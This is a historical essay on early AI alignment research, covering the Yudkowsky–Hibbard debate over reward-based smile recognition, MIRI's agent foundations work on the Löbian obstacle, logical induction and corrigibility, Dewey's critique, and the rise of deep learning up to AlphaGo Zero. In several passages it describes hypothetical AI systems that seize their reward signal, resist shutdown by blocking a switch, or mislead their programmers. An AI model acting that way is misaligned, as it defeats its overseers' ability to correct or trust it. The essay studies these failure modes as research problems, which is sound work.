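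Yudkowsky warned in a footnote that the story may be apocryphal, because he had found retellings but no first-hand report. But the general problem is real. The hospital model that misjudged asthma patients made the same kind of mistake.

### A machine that wants people to smile

Yudkowsky's next example was a published proposal from 2001, in which Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, suggested giving intelligent machines emotions instead of restraining them with laws. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then wire the finished recognizer into more intelligent machines as their source of reward. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by experience which actions bring it more reward, so the machines would learn to make people happy.

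Yudkowsky asked whether the recognizer would also respond to a tiny picture of a smiley face. While the AI is weak, it can get its reward only by doing things that make people smile, so it seems to work as intended. Once it is powerful enough, it might get far more reward by covering the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. By then its makers couldn't correct it, because their frowns would barely reduce its total reward.

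Hibbard argued in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) that this scenario contradicts itself, because it requires an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a person. He also said he had never proposed using the Army's kind of neural network. He described reinforcement learning as a way of separating a system's motives from its means, and said many different algorithms could implement it, including ones that nobody had invented yet.

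In his email, Yudkowsky answered that being able to tell two things apart is different from classifying them as someone intended. He made up a training set of 3 human smiles, labeled positive, and 12 dogs, cats, boats and cars, labeled negative. The rules "human smiles" and "anything that looks like a smile" both classify all 15 correctly. He also made up a set of 18 new items, including 2 human smiles and 3 smiley faces. The first rule selects 2 of these items and the second selects 5. An AI can see every difference between a smile and a smiley face and still follow the second rule, because the training pictures don't show which rule the trainers had in mind. Yudkowsky wrote that a neural network "the size of a planet" would have made the same mistake about the tanks.

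By this time Hibbard had given up the fixed recognizer. In his 2004 design, the AI would keep learning what human happiness is and be rewarded when people agreed with its judgments. Yudkowsky saw the same problem in this design, since the AI might count tiny loudspeakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as agreement. Hibbard replied that people constantly rely on a shared understanding of words like "human", and that a sufficiently intelligent mind would learn this consensus if it was rewarded for agreeing with people. He doubted anyone could prove an AI would stay friendly forever, so he thought making friendliness "more likely" was about the best anyone could do.

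Hibbard was probably right that a superintelligence would understand what people mean by "happy", and Yudkowsky had already accepted that it could tell a smile from a smiley face. But an AI can understand what people mean without having that as its goal. Its goals depend on what its reward system responds to, and Hibbard assumed that this would be real agreement from real people. Checking this would require looking inside a trained reward system, and neither of them had a method for doing so.

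The two sides later grew closer. Hibbard's website, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, lists a September 2012 note titled "The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column", about the article Yudkowsky had criticized. In December 2012 the Singularity Institute gave Hibbard a prize for a paper on AGI safety, and he became a research associate there.

The philosopher Colin Allen objected instead that Yudkowsky's advice was correct but too general to act on. In comments published with *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), a shortened version of Yudkowsky's chapter, he compared it to "buy low, sell high". He had first heard the tank story more than 25 years earlier and didn't think it taught anything new. He also complained that Yudkowsky cited nothing later than 2004, although researchers had since published specific designs for well-behaved autonomous systems, and that Yudkowsky didn't explain how a system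 in training would become a superintelligence. Allen thought the risks might depend on whether AI developed through explicit reasoning or through less explicit, bottom-up processes, and on whether it came from self-driving cars or military robots.

Allen was right that Yudkowsky gave engineers nowhere to begin. He also pointed out that engineers never start with only a goal, because they modify designs they have inherited. That practice makes the nightmare scenario more plausible. If the designs that already work are opaque, engineers will probably build AGI from opaque parts unless someone develops an alternative first.

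### Rules, nodes and names

In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, looked for alternatives to opaque methods. MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* reviews what engineers had written about using AI where a failure could kill people. He summarized what he called a common view, that logical systems are generally more transparent than statistical ones because anyone can check a logical system's written statements for contradictions. Some methods that learn from data, such as decision trees, are exceptions.

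The methods that predict best tend to be among the least transparent. Muehlhauser quoted a 2009 study by Nusser, who found that neural networks predict well but are hard to interpret, while rules, decision trees and linear models are easy to interpret but limited in what they can predict. Muehlhauser thought reliability should take priority over capability in safety-critical systems, and above all in AGI. But a company that just wants accurate predictions has an incentive to put capability first.

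Logical systems are also well suited to formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise description of what it should do. Engineers have applied it to flight controls, pacemakers, compilers and the cores of operating systems. Chip makers became especially interested after Intel lost about $500 million because of a flaw that made its Pentium processor get some divisions wrong.

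A proof like this covers every possible input, which testing cannot do, but it depends on the description. Engineers might prove that a pacemaker's program never lets more than two seconds pass without a heartbeat. The proof wouldn't show that two seconds is safe for a particular patient, or that the wire to the heart won't break. Muehlhauser quotes John Fox, who wrote in 1993 that such a guarantee is only as good as the designers' ability to anticipate what might go wrong. Proofs are also laborious. CICS, a large IBM system, was often cited as a success for formal methods, but its developers applied those methods to only about a tenth of it. The makers of an AGI would also have to describe "benefits people" precisely enough to prove anything about it.

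The readability of logical systems can also be an illusion. Yudkowsky had made this point in 2002 by replacing the token "hamburger" with a code, and the AI researcher Drew McDermott had made it in 1976. McDermott's paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* criticized colleagues for naming parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to produce, a habit he called "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who labels the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND may fool himself and others into thinking that it understands. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it did.

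The same trick would help an auditor. A bank's program might have a rule to lend money to anyone who is TRUSTWORTHY, which sounds sensible. The only other rule that mentions the word applies it to people who have kept the same phone number for five years. If the auditor replaces TRUSTWORTHY with G0034, she can see that the bank is lending to people who don't change their phone numbers. The program is still easier to check than a neural network because she can find and read the second rule, though with only two rules there is little to find.

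Muehlhauser compared a set of logical rules with a Bayesian network, a statistical model in which each node stands for a variable and the links show how the variables depend on one another. A system of 200 rules might be easier to understand than a network of 200 nodes, but he wasn't sure that this would hold for 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes.

Checking rules for conflicts quickly becomes impractical as their number grows. An auditor comparing every pair among 200 rules has 19,900 pairs to check, which takes about five and a half hours at one pair a second. With 100,000 rules, she has nearly 5 billion pairs and needs 158 years, and she still won't have looked for conflicts among three or more rules. People can at least query a Bayesian network for the probability of a statement. A logical system may not give a comparable answer, because it might search indefinitely without proving or disproving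 the statement. But the Bayesian network's answer is useful only if people know what its nodes represent. Muehlhauser noted that a network with hundreds of nodes that match no familiar concept may be no clearer than a large neural network.

Muehlhauser also wondered how much transparency depends on the tools people use to inspect a system. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, partly because the ship's displays were confusing and the crew misread the situation, even though the information was in the system. Better tools might make opaque methods easier to understand. Some researchers had tried to extract readable rules from neural networks, and others had worked out which inputs would most strongly activate a particular unit. Muehlhauser called the rule-extraction methods primitive, but he suggested investing in ways to make opaque methods more transparent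 as well as in methods that were already transparent.

### Borrowing from the brain

MIRI observed that the human brain is itself mostly a black box. A complete copy of one in a computer would at first be a black box too, even though researchers could search all of its data. Bostrom discussed such copies, called whole brain emulations, in *Superintelligence* (2014). Engineers could in principle build one without a theory of intelligence if they could scan a brain in enough detail and simulate its parts accurately. Bostrom saw some safety advantages in emulations, because one might keep the motives of the person whose brain it copied, and people would have a better idea of what it could do.

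But emulation research might let engineers borrow some of the brain's mechanisms before anyone could copy a whole brain or explain how it works. Bostrom called the result neuromorphic AI and thought it might be an especially unsafe kind. It might lack the human motives of an emulation, and its makers wouldn't have the understanding needed to design an AI from first principles. He therefore saw a risk in speeding up emulation research, even for people who would prefer emulations to AI.

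Yudkowsky had considered emulation in 2008 and expected AI to come first, because researchers who could scan a brain in enough detail to emulate it would already have spent years learning how its circuits work. He compared improving a copied brain to enlarging a bird to the size of a 747, which he thought would be harder than building the 747. Bostrom worried that engineers might need only a small part of that knowledge to build something powerful. Deep learning was already drawing on how parts of the brain work, in particular the visual system. Muehlhauser noted this in his review, which gave deep learning two sentences and a footnote, and he also noted that it tended not to be transparent.

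## A mathematical theory of trustworthy agents, 2012 to 2017

At the start of 2013, MIRI shifted its attention from strategy research to mathematics. Yudkowsky had tried to describe a whole mind in 2002, but MIRI's researchers now looked for narrower questions about how an ideal agent should reason. They could state these questions fairly exactly but couldn't answer them, even for a computer with unlimited time and memory. They called this work agent foundations.

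### Ideal agents before real ones

In October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser defended the new strategy to three people who doubted it. The three were Holden Karnofsky, then co-CEO of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, who now runs Anthropic. MIRI (2014) published an edited and partly paraphrased transcript of the conversation.

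Yudkowsky compared the problem to building a theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs. He thought a designer should first know what a perfect one would do with infinite computing power before looking for shortcuts. He also expected about 10% of the work to go into the rule by which the AI learned what to value, and 90% into building the rest of the AI so that the rule kept working while the AI rewrote itself.

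Muehlhauser's reasons were more practical. Other organizations had taken over community building and strategy, but nobody else was doing the technical work. He expected mathematical problems to attract very able people and be taken more seriously in universities. He also thought MIRI would learn some things about strategy only by trying to solve the technical problems.

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out the resulting research agenda and justified it with the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step in a calculation follows from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could in principle play perfectly. It would list every move, every reply and so on to the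 end of the game, then work backwards from the won positions. No computer can finish that list, but programmers can use the idea to understand what their shortcuts approximate. For example, a program that looks six moves ahead and estimates who is winning does part of Shannon's calculation.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted to develop a theory of intelligence, as Shannon had done for chess. They knew that practice often comes before theory, and that developers might reach superintelligence with methods nobody understood. They wanted the theory first because they thought it unlikely that anyone could align such a system.

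### What existing theories left out

The best existing theory of an ideal learner was Ray Solomonoff's, published in 1964. His learner considers every program that could be producing its observations, gives more weight to shorter programs, and discards those that predict wrongly. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended this to an agent called AIXI, which also chooses actions to get as much reward as possible. Both would need unlimited computing power, and both are separate from the world they study, connected to it only through observations and, in AIXI's case, actions.

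A real AI is part of its world, and its memory sits in chips that it might alter. Soares and Fallenstein use an experiment from 2002 to illustrate how much a model can leave out. In the experiment, a genetic algorithm had to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The algorithm turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation with only the parts that seemed relevant would never have produced this solution.

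AIXI's goal is also a problem, because an agent that maximizes a reward signal may find it easiest to seize control of the signal. Designers would prefer a goal that refers to the world, such as producing diamond, which they might define as carbon atoms in a certain arrangement. If the AI later adopts a theory of physics without atoms, it will need some way to identify diamond in terms of the new theory.

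Decision theory, the study of how to choose, also had a gap. Suppose an agent plays a game against an exact copy of itself. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its opponent's move as fixed will defect, because that earns it 1 point more whichever move the opponent makes. Its copy reasons identically, so each gets 1 point when both could have had 2. A better theory would take into account that the two must act alike. It would also have to cover an opponent that runs the same method in another programming language, or one that makes the same choice only 98% of the time. Nobody knew how to define what such an opponent would do if the agent chose differently.

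Standard probability theory also assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Soares and Fallenstein describe a box containing an elaborate machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone who knows every part of the machine may still be unable to work out which chute the ball will come from. She is uncertain about the result of a calculation, and the theory allows her to assign it only a probability of 0 or 1. An AI would face the same problem whenever it tried to predict what a long program would do.

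The agenda's remaining question about reliable reasoning was how an agent could judge a successor smarter than itself. Engineers could use existing methods to verify that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but an AI general running a whole war would be much harder to verify because it would invent strategies that nobody had listed.

Soares and Fallenstein also wanted agents that let people correct them. They thought an agent that was uncertain about its values and willing to learn about them could still resist any change to the framework it used for learning. This objection applies to Yudkowsky's external reference semantics from 2001, at least if the programmers made a mistake in how the AI interpreted their corrections.

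Yudkowsky and Steinhardt had already argued about a small version of the problem. Yudkowsky asked for an agent that tries to stack red blocks as high as possible but lets people switch it off. Steinhardt suggested requiring it to shut down whenever a certain light came on. Yudkowsky replied that the agent would still put its hand in the way when someone reached for the light switch, because it could stack more blocks if the light stayed off. Steinhardt agreed but thought researchers would have to solve several other problems before they could make progress on that one.

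Adjusting the agent's goal so that it accepts shutdown is difficult. If a finished tower is worth 10 points and a shutdown is worth 0, the agent gains by guarding the shutdown switch. If its makers raise the value of a shutdown to 12, it gains by pressing the switch itself. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, proposed making the two outcomes worth the same. Soares and Fallenstein considered this only a partial solution, because an agent that doesn't care whether anyone presses the switch has no reason to keep it working.

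### Why a proof system can't vouch for itself

MIRI made the question about successors precise by imagining an AI with a formal system, T, consisting of axioms and rules for drawing conclusions from them. The AI carries out a plan only if T proves that the plan is safe, and it is considering whether to build a smarter successor that follows the same rule. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls an agent "tiling" if it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which then do the same.

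The AI can't work out in advance everything a smarter successor will do, just as Deep Blue's programmers couldn't foresee its moves. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. The AI therefore has to argue in general terms:

1. The successor will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
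3. Therefore every action the successor takes will be safe.

To act on this argument, the AI must prove each line in T. It can prove the first by reading the successor's code, but the second causes trouble. If T has already proved that opening a certain valve is safe, the AI can use that result. But the successor will rely on proofs that the AI has never seen, so the AI needs T to prove, for every statement S, "if T proves S, then S is true."

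In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed what happens when a system proves this. If T proves "if T proves S, then S is true" for some statement S, then T also proves S. To see why, let S be "opening the valve is safe", and assume that T trusts its own proofs about the valve. By a method that Kurt Gödel invented, a logician can write a sentence L that refers to its own provability:

L = "If T proves L, then opening the valve is safe."

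T can now reason as follows:

1. Suppose T proves L. T can check that proof, so it also proves "T proves L".
2. From L and "T proves L" together, T proves that opening the valve is safe.
3. T trusts its own proofs about the valve, so opening the valve is safe.
4. Steps 1 to 3 establish that if T proves L, then opening the valve is safe. This is exactly the sentence L, so T has now proved L.
5. Since T has proved L, opening the valve is safe.

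The argument uses no information about the valve, so it works equally well for "opening the valve is dangerous" and for "0 = 1". A system that trusted all its own proofs would therefore prove every statement, and an AI that used it would approve every plan. If T is consistent, meaning it never proves a contradiction, it can't prove the second line of the AI's argument. The AI then can't approve its successor, even though the successor is just as careful. MIRI named this problem the Löbian obstacle.

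The same theorem can help agents cooperate. In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, studied programs that read each other's code before playing the game in which two copies can cooperate or defect. One such program cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program cooperate if they have enough time to search for a proof. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate. The statement "if it is provable that both cooperate, then both cooperate" is therefore itself provable, and by Löb's theorem so is "both cooperate". The programs make the proof's conclusion true by acting on it, whereas a proof about a valve has no effect on the valve.

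### A chain of systems that runs out

An AI can get around the obstacle by using a stronger system than its successor's. Call the successor's system T₀, and let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true. Löb's theorem causes no contradiction, because T₁ includes this assumption only about T₀'s proofs, not about its own. An AI that uses T₁ can therefore approve a successor that uses T₀. T₂ can be built from T₁ in the same way, T₃ from T₂, and so on.

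The makers take no extra logical risk by starting high in the chain, since every system in it is sound if T₀ is. But each successor, though more intelligent than its parent, has to use a weaker logical system. An AI that starts with T₃ can have three generations of descendants, and the last of them, using T₀, can't approve another. Makers who expected the million rewrites that Yudkowsky and his colleagues had imagined in 2010 would have to start with T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀.

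Merging all the numbered systems into one doesn't help. The merged system can prove that every system in the chain is reliable, but it can't prove that it is reliable itself, so an AI that uses it can't approve a successor that uses the same system.

Soares and Fallenstein reported other partial solutions, but no complete one. Soares later claimed to have solved the original self-trust problem.

MIRI thought less depended on this obstacle than it might seem. Yudkowsky had said several times that it wasn't a big obstacle to AI. Steinhardt took him to mean that it was a small one, but Yudkowsky meant that it might not be an obstacle at all, because a real AI might use a method of reasoning in which the problem never arises. He valued the problem because it was exact enough for other people to work on, which was rare in his field.

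He also wanted an AI to use probabilities for the outside world, which he thought logic described badly, and proofs only for its own reasoning methods. It might prove, for instance, that a rewrite would on average improve how it learned from evidence. He wanted to avoid a separate chance of error at every rewrite. Soares and Fallenstein expected real agents to rely mostly on probabilities too, but noted that many of the same paradoxes had reappeared in early attempts to combine probability with logic.

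### Prices for mathematical claims

A possible way out was to require slightly less than certainty. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who worked with MIRI, had been developing a probabilistic logic since a workshop in November 2012. A formal system can't define exactly which of its own statements are true. Christiano suggested that this limit came from demanding infinite precision, and that a system might be able to describe its own probabilities to any finite precision.

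In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published a more general theory called logical induction. It treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market. Each mathematical claim has a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 30 cents means the reasoner considers the claim 30% likely. Each day the reasoner sets new prices, and a slow theorem prover settles a few more claims.

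The traders in this market are computer programs. A trader is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³. A trader exploits the market if it can never lose more than a fixed amount, but its possible winnings grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues require only that no efficient trader can exploit the market.

This condition has many consequences. One is that the prices of a claim and its opposite must add up to $1 in the long run. If each cost 45 cents, a trader could buy both for 90 cents and receive $1, whichever was true. If such gaps kept appearing, the trader could collect 10 cents again and again, which the condition rules out.

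The distant digits of π are a less obvious case. On day n, let the market set a price for the claim that digit number 10ⁿ of π is a 7. By day 20 the claim concerns the hundred-quintillionth digit, which no efficient trader can work out in the time it has. As far as anyone can tell, though, about one digit in ten is a 7. If the market keeps charging 15 cents for these claims, a trader can sell one share of each. It keeps the 15 cents nine times in ten, and loses 85 cents the other time. Its average profit per share is:

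0.9 × $0.15 − 0.1 × $0.85 = $0.05

The trader can limit its risk by waiting for earlier claims to be settled before it sells more. Over time it would earn an unlimited amount, so the market can't keep charging 15 cents. If the price stayed at 5 cents, another trader could make the same profit by buying. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, unless some efficient trader can find a pattern in the digits. The reasoner now has a sensible probability for a fact that is already fixed but it has no time to calculate. The owner of the box with two chutes needed to make this kind of judgment.

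Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that produces such prices. It lists all the efficient traders, adds them to the market gradually with limited budgets, and combines their trades. Each day it searches for prices at which the combined traders can make almost no profit, whatever the truth turns out to be. A theorem guarantees that such prices exist.

Nobody could use this algorithm in practice, because it has to simulate a growing number of mostly useless traders and search through combinations of prices. With just 100 claims and 100 possible prices for each, there are 10²⁰⁰ combinations. The guarantee also holds only in the long run, so a market could set absurd prices for its first billion days and still satisfy the condition if its later prices were good enough.

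A reasoner of this kind can also learn to trust its own future prices more than its present ones, and it avoids the paradox because this trust allows for small errors. This is a step towards trusting a successor, but the theory covers only beliefs, not how an agent should choose actions, including whether to build the successor. MIRI considered logical induction serious progress on two, perhaps three, of its main open problems.

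### The intended users

Like Shannon's perfect chess player, these results were meant to show builders what good reasoning consists of. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that a general theory would help people design and evaluate practical methods "even if it is too idealized to be directly implemented". Without one, builders would have to rely on intuition.

In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of approaching some AGI project thirty years later and handing it results that would make its AI safe. The project would have to be far more worried about safety than any existing one, and to have worked that way from the start, though it didn't have to be MIRI. Muehlhauser compared it to the teams that write autopilot software, who choose a different architecture from people who just want something that works. Muehlhauser thought the easiest route to AGI was probably a "massive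 kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". If he was right, MIRI's results would help only builders who chose a harder route than their competitors.

The plan allowed for some trained parts. Amodei asked Yudkowsky whether he would build a Friendly AI with a vision system that Google had trained as a kind of neural network. Yudkowsky was basically happy with that, provided that the learning algorithm was reasonably well understood and the system only formed beliefs about what it saw. He would worry if a similar component chose the AI's policies or controlled how the AI rewrote itself. He also remarked that neural networks had lost, and Steinhardt told him that they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky answered that the newer networks were easier to inspect than the old ones.

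According to MIRI's (2014) summary of the disagreements, Steinhardt doubted that logical methods would scale up to human-level AI and thought statistical methods could be very robust. Yudkowsky trusted statistics under the conditions that had been tested. If 1,000 items drawn at random from a barrel are all good, the next one will very probably be good too. But he argued that an AI that becomes superintelligent is no longer in the situation where people tested it. Steinhardt replied that an AI that couldn't cope with new situations wouldn't become very intelligent.

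Yudkowsky answered that beliefs and goals fail differently. An AI that believes things fall upward will soon make bad predictions, and it must then correct the belief or stop working. If a fault changes a tenth of its goal, nothing in the world will contradict the new goal. This is a good reply to Steinhardt's point about competence, but it doesn't show that proofs are the best way to protect a goal.

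They also disagreed about how hard it would be to interpret an AI. Steinhardt and Amodei thought it shouldn't be too difficult to examine the internal state of an AI that only answered questions. Yudkowsky expected researchers to keep getting their algorithms to work before trying to interpret them. An AI might describe part of its plan as a "malaria curing efficiency modulator" when that part was really another AI. He said that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier. Amodei called this the linchpin of the whole debate. Agent foundations had little to offer on it, since no one could use its results to find out what a trained network believed.

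### Dewey's doubts and MIRI's replies

In 2017 Daniel Dewey assessed agent foundations for Open Philanthropy, where he led work on technical AI safety. The funder had supported MIRI the year before. Dewey agreed with much of MIRI's case, including that AIXI and standard decision theory were unsatisfying for the reasons MIRI gave. He also agreed that people should worry about an advanced AI if nobody could describe its workings well enough to be confident in it. But he gave a mature version of MIRI's theory only about a 10% chance of significantly helping to align such an AI. He would have said 20% if people were doing little other alignment research.

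Dewey knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete mathematical description of ideal reasoning to find or fix a problem in a working AI system. The closest existing examples, Solomonoff's theory and AIXI, did not seem to have helped in this way. Someone could in theory describe a neural network that predicts its next input as an approximation of Solomonoff's learner, but Dewey doubted that the description would help anyone understand how the network worked or when it would fail. He admitted that researchers might not have tried hard enough. Much of his remaining hope rested on the possibility that advanced AI would be quite different from the systems of 2017.

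Dewey also gave weight to other researchers' opinions. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review MIRI papers, and had consulted its own technical advisors. Some reviewers found parts of the work new and impressive, but overall they saw little potential for it to reduce the risks. Dewey recognized that MIRI's unusual style and its distance from universities might explain part of this. He thought highly of its decision theory work, for example, but few professional philosophers had taken it up.

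He instead favored training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrated or approved of, an approach he took largely from Christiano. He thought it suited existing machine learning. It also didn't require researchers to find and solve every important problem in the theory of reasoning before building anything.

Soares replied that MIRI didn't expect AGI to be free of bugs or proven safe. He thought a serious design flaw would most likely stop the system from working. He worried more about small early decisions that are hard to reverse, and compared them to the choice in the early 1970s of how the programming language C marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security holes. He argued that AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas that the field was already using. He considered the work of Bayes, Turing and Shannon a better guide to what basic theory could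 do, and pointed out that machine learning researchers still justified some of their methods with Bayes's theory of probability.

Dewey then asked which particular failures MIRI's research would prevent. MIRI answered that it had several kinds in mind, such as an AI that misleads its programmers, but that its open problems didn't correspond one-to-one with these failures. It said a better understanding of reasoning would help with many of them at once.

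This reply makes the research hard to test, because no single failure would show whether it had helped. Soares was right that AIXI is weak evidence against a new theory if AIXI's parts were already familiar. But his best examples are theories that engineers use when they choose a method, and the people who train a large network don't choose how it will reason. A theory of good reasoning might help them recognize bad reasoning in the finished network, but only if they could first read the network's reasoning.

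Dewey still favored funding some of the work, because few other organizations would do it if MIRI stopped and because he respected MIRI's researchers enough to think they might be right. He thought MIRI was about the right size to find out, and was undecided about paying for it to grow. In 2016 MIRI had divided its research time between the 2014 agenda and a second agenda, on aligning systems built with machine learning. In early 2017, before Dewey published his assessment, it had shifted much of its attention to other new lines of research.

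## Deep learning's successes and the split over how to respond, 2012 to 2018

While MIRI was working out how an ideal agent should reason, neural networks became the most successful method in AI. When Yudkowsky warned against them in 2008, one of their best-known achievements was reading handwritten digits. By the end of 2017, a network had learned Go in three days by playing against itself and was stronger than any human player.

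### Photographs and video games

The first big result came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a network, later called AlexNet, in the ImageNet contest. For each photograph, a program was allowed five guesses at which of 1,000 kinds of object it showed. All five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

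The runner-up relied on features that people had designed, such as counts of the edges running in each direction within a small patch of the image. AlexNet, which had eight layers and about 60 million weights, learned its features by gradient descent on 1.2 million labeled photographs. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games.

In Yudkowsky's 2002 design, programmers would have written the layers that detect edges and shading. Krizhevsky and his colleagues displayed the weights of AlexNet's first layer as images, and many were plainly edge detectors that nobody had programmed. The weights of the later layers had no such obvious meaning.

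AlexNet had little effect on alignment research at first. A year after the contest, Yudkowsky was still saying that neural networks had lost.

DeepMind then trained networks to play Atari video games, publishing first results in 2013 and a fuller study in 2015. The network received the last four screens and produced a number for each joystick action, which estimated the future score if the player took that action. Suppose it gives "left" a value of 5. The program moves left, earns 1 point, and reaches a screen where the best action has a value of 6. Future points count slightly less than immediate ones, by a factor of 0.99, so a better estimate for "left" would have been:

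1 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.94

Gradient descent adjusts the weights to move the estimate of 5 a little closer to 6.94. After millions of such corrections, the estimates can become good enough to use for choosing moves.

DeepMind used the same design and settings for 49 games, training a new network for each. In 29 of them, the program achieved more than 75% of a professional tester's score. It scored nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must do a long series of things correctly before earning any points. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, somewhat overstated these results by describing the Atari program as superhuman on dozens of games, but his main point was that DeepMind had used one learning method instead of experts on each game.

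### AlphaGo

Go was much harder for computers than chess because a player has more moves to choose from and there is no simple way to tell who is ahead. According to Wikipedia's article *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, the best programs before 2015 played only as well as strong amateurs, and Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, said experts had expected a win over a top professional to take another ten years.

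DeepMind's AlphaGo combined two kinds of network with a search through possible continuations. A policy network learned to predict experts' moves from 30 million positions, then improved by playing against itself. A value network estimated the probability of winning from a given position. The search used the policy network to decide which moves to examine and the value network to help evaluate the resulting positions. With 250 legal moves at each turn, there are about 3.9 billion ways to play the next four moves. If the policy network picks five promising moves at each turn, only 625 of these remain to be searched.

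AlphaGo's programmers had written its search and knew why it worked, but they couldn't see how its neural networks arrived at the evaluations that guided the search. Gibney (2016) quoted an observer who contrasted AlphaGo with a hand-crafted program, "where you know all the nuances of what you can do".

AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015, and DeepMind announced the result the following January. Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that he had earlier said in private that it would be a warning sign if a neural algorithm suddenly played Go far better than the trend predicted. The result alarmed him because it suggested that human intelligence is "not that complicated" and that existing algorithms had begun to capture some of its foundations. He didn't conclude that deep learning in particular would lead to AGI.

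One LessWrong reader objected that people could have made the same argument when programs first beat professionals at checkers or chess. Another noted that AlphaGo's method required plenty of data, which didn't exist for tasks such as proving theorems. Both objections were reasonable at the time. Yudkowsky himself had said that Deep Blue's victory was no such sign, but he treated AlphaGo differently because people seem to play Go largely by intuition, and a learned network had now reproduced some of that intuition.

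In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 at Go while tens of millions watched online. *The Concept of 'Cat Face'* (Taylor, 2016) calls Lee the world's best player.

During the match, Yudkowsky explained why professionals had mistaken some of AlphaGo's moves for errors. The program maximized its chance of winning, regardless of the margin. For example, if one move wins by 20 points in 80 of 100 continuations, and another wins by half a point in 90, AlphaGo chooses the second. To a person, it may not seem to be winning until the game is nearly over. Yudkowsky compared the spectators to someone in the 11th century who sees a complete diagram of an air conditioner but can't tell that it would cool a house, because they don't know the physics.

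Then AlphaGo lost the fourth game after some strange moves. Yudkowsky added a note saying that this at least partly invalidated what he had written, and that nobody yet knew whether the cause was a superficial bug or a fundamental flaw. He now suspected that AlphaGo was "superhuman with bugs". MIRI had not thought much about such systems, he wrote, partly because their behavior depends on how people build them. They also arise only when an AI rewrites itself little or not at all, a case MIRI was just beginning to consider. AlphaGo had become superhuman at Go without being able to improve its own design.

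### Should MIRI change course?

After the match, a participant in a LessWrong discussion, also titled *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, wrote that Yudkowsky "was probably wrong to bet against" neural networks, and asked whether MIRI should rethink its approach. Another participant answered that MIRI had always been at a disadvantage because it had fewer resources than its competitors and had to choose a design it could predictably make Friendly, while they could choose whatever worked best. This person had opposed MIRI's move into AI research for that reason, but knew of only one other developed approach, Christiano's.

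Someone else suggested that MIRI study how modern networks behave in new situations, forecast where they would improve next, and work out which parts of Friendliness would become easier or harder. Someone replied that MIRI would then have to persuade the people who trained networks to work on the hard parts. Those researchers were busy racing toward the next milestone and had little reason to listen to MIRI, which had built its reputation among mathematicians and decision theorists. One participant described MIRI's actual strategy as a bet that its unusual approach would turn out much easier or better than the mainstream one, and called that outcome "increasingly unlikely but still not impossible".

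The exchange revealed a weakness in the old plan that better mathematics couldn't fix. If a company could reach AGI by training larger networks, MIRI would have to finish a transparent design first or produce something the company could use.

### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. It began with random play, and after three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had played Lee Sedol.

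One network now both suggested moves and estimated the chance of winning. Suppose that in some position it gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 40%. The search tries 1,600 continuations, finds that B leads to better positions, and spends 1,200 of them on B. DeepMind then trains the network to give A 25% and B 75% in such positions, and to predict who eventually won the game. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and that search provides better targets for the next round of training.

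In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence in his argument, ongoing since 2008, with the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected AI to improve through many specialized parts and much accumulated knowledge from many companies, so that no single project would pull far ahead. DeepMind had instead discarded centuries of human Go knowledge, simplified its program, and got a stronger player that needed only four of Google's specialized chips. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never seriously challenging a professional to far surpassing professionals, without any AI redesigning itself.

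MIRI (2017) listed his post in its November newsletter along with a response from Hanson. Hanson thought that one capable system built mainly from one simple tool was little evidence of how complex a broadly capable system must be. He argued that the best evidence was the complexity of the broadest existing systems, such as the human brain.

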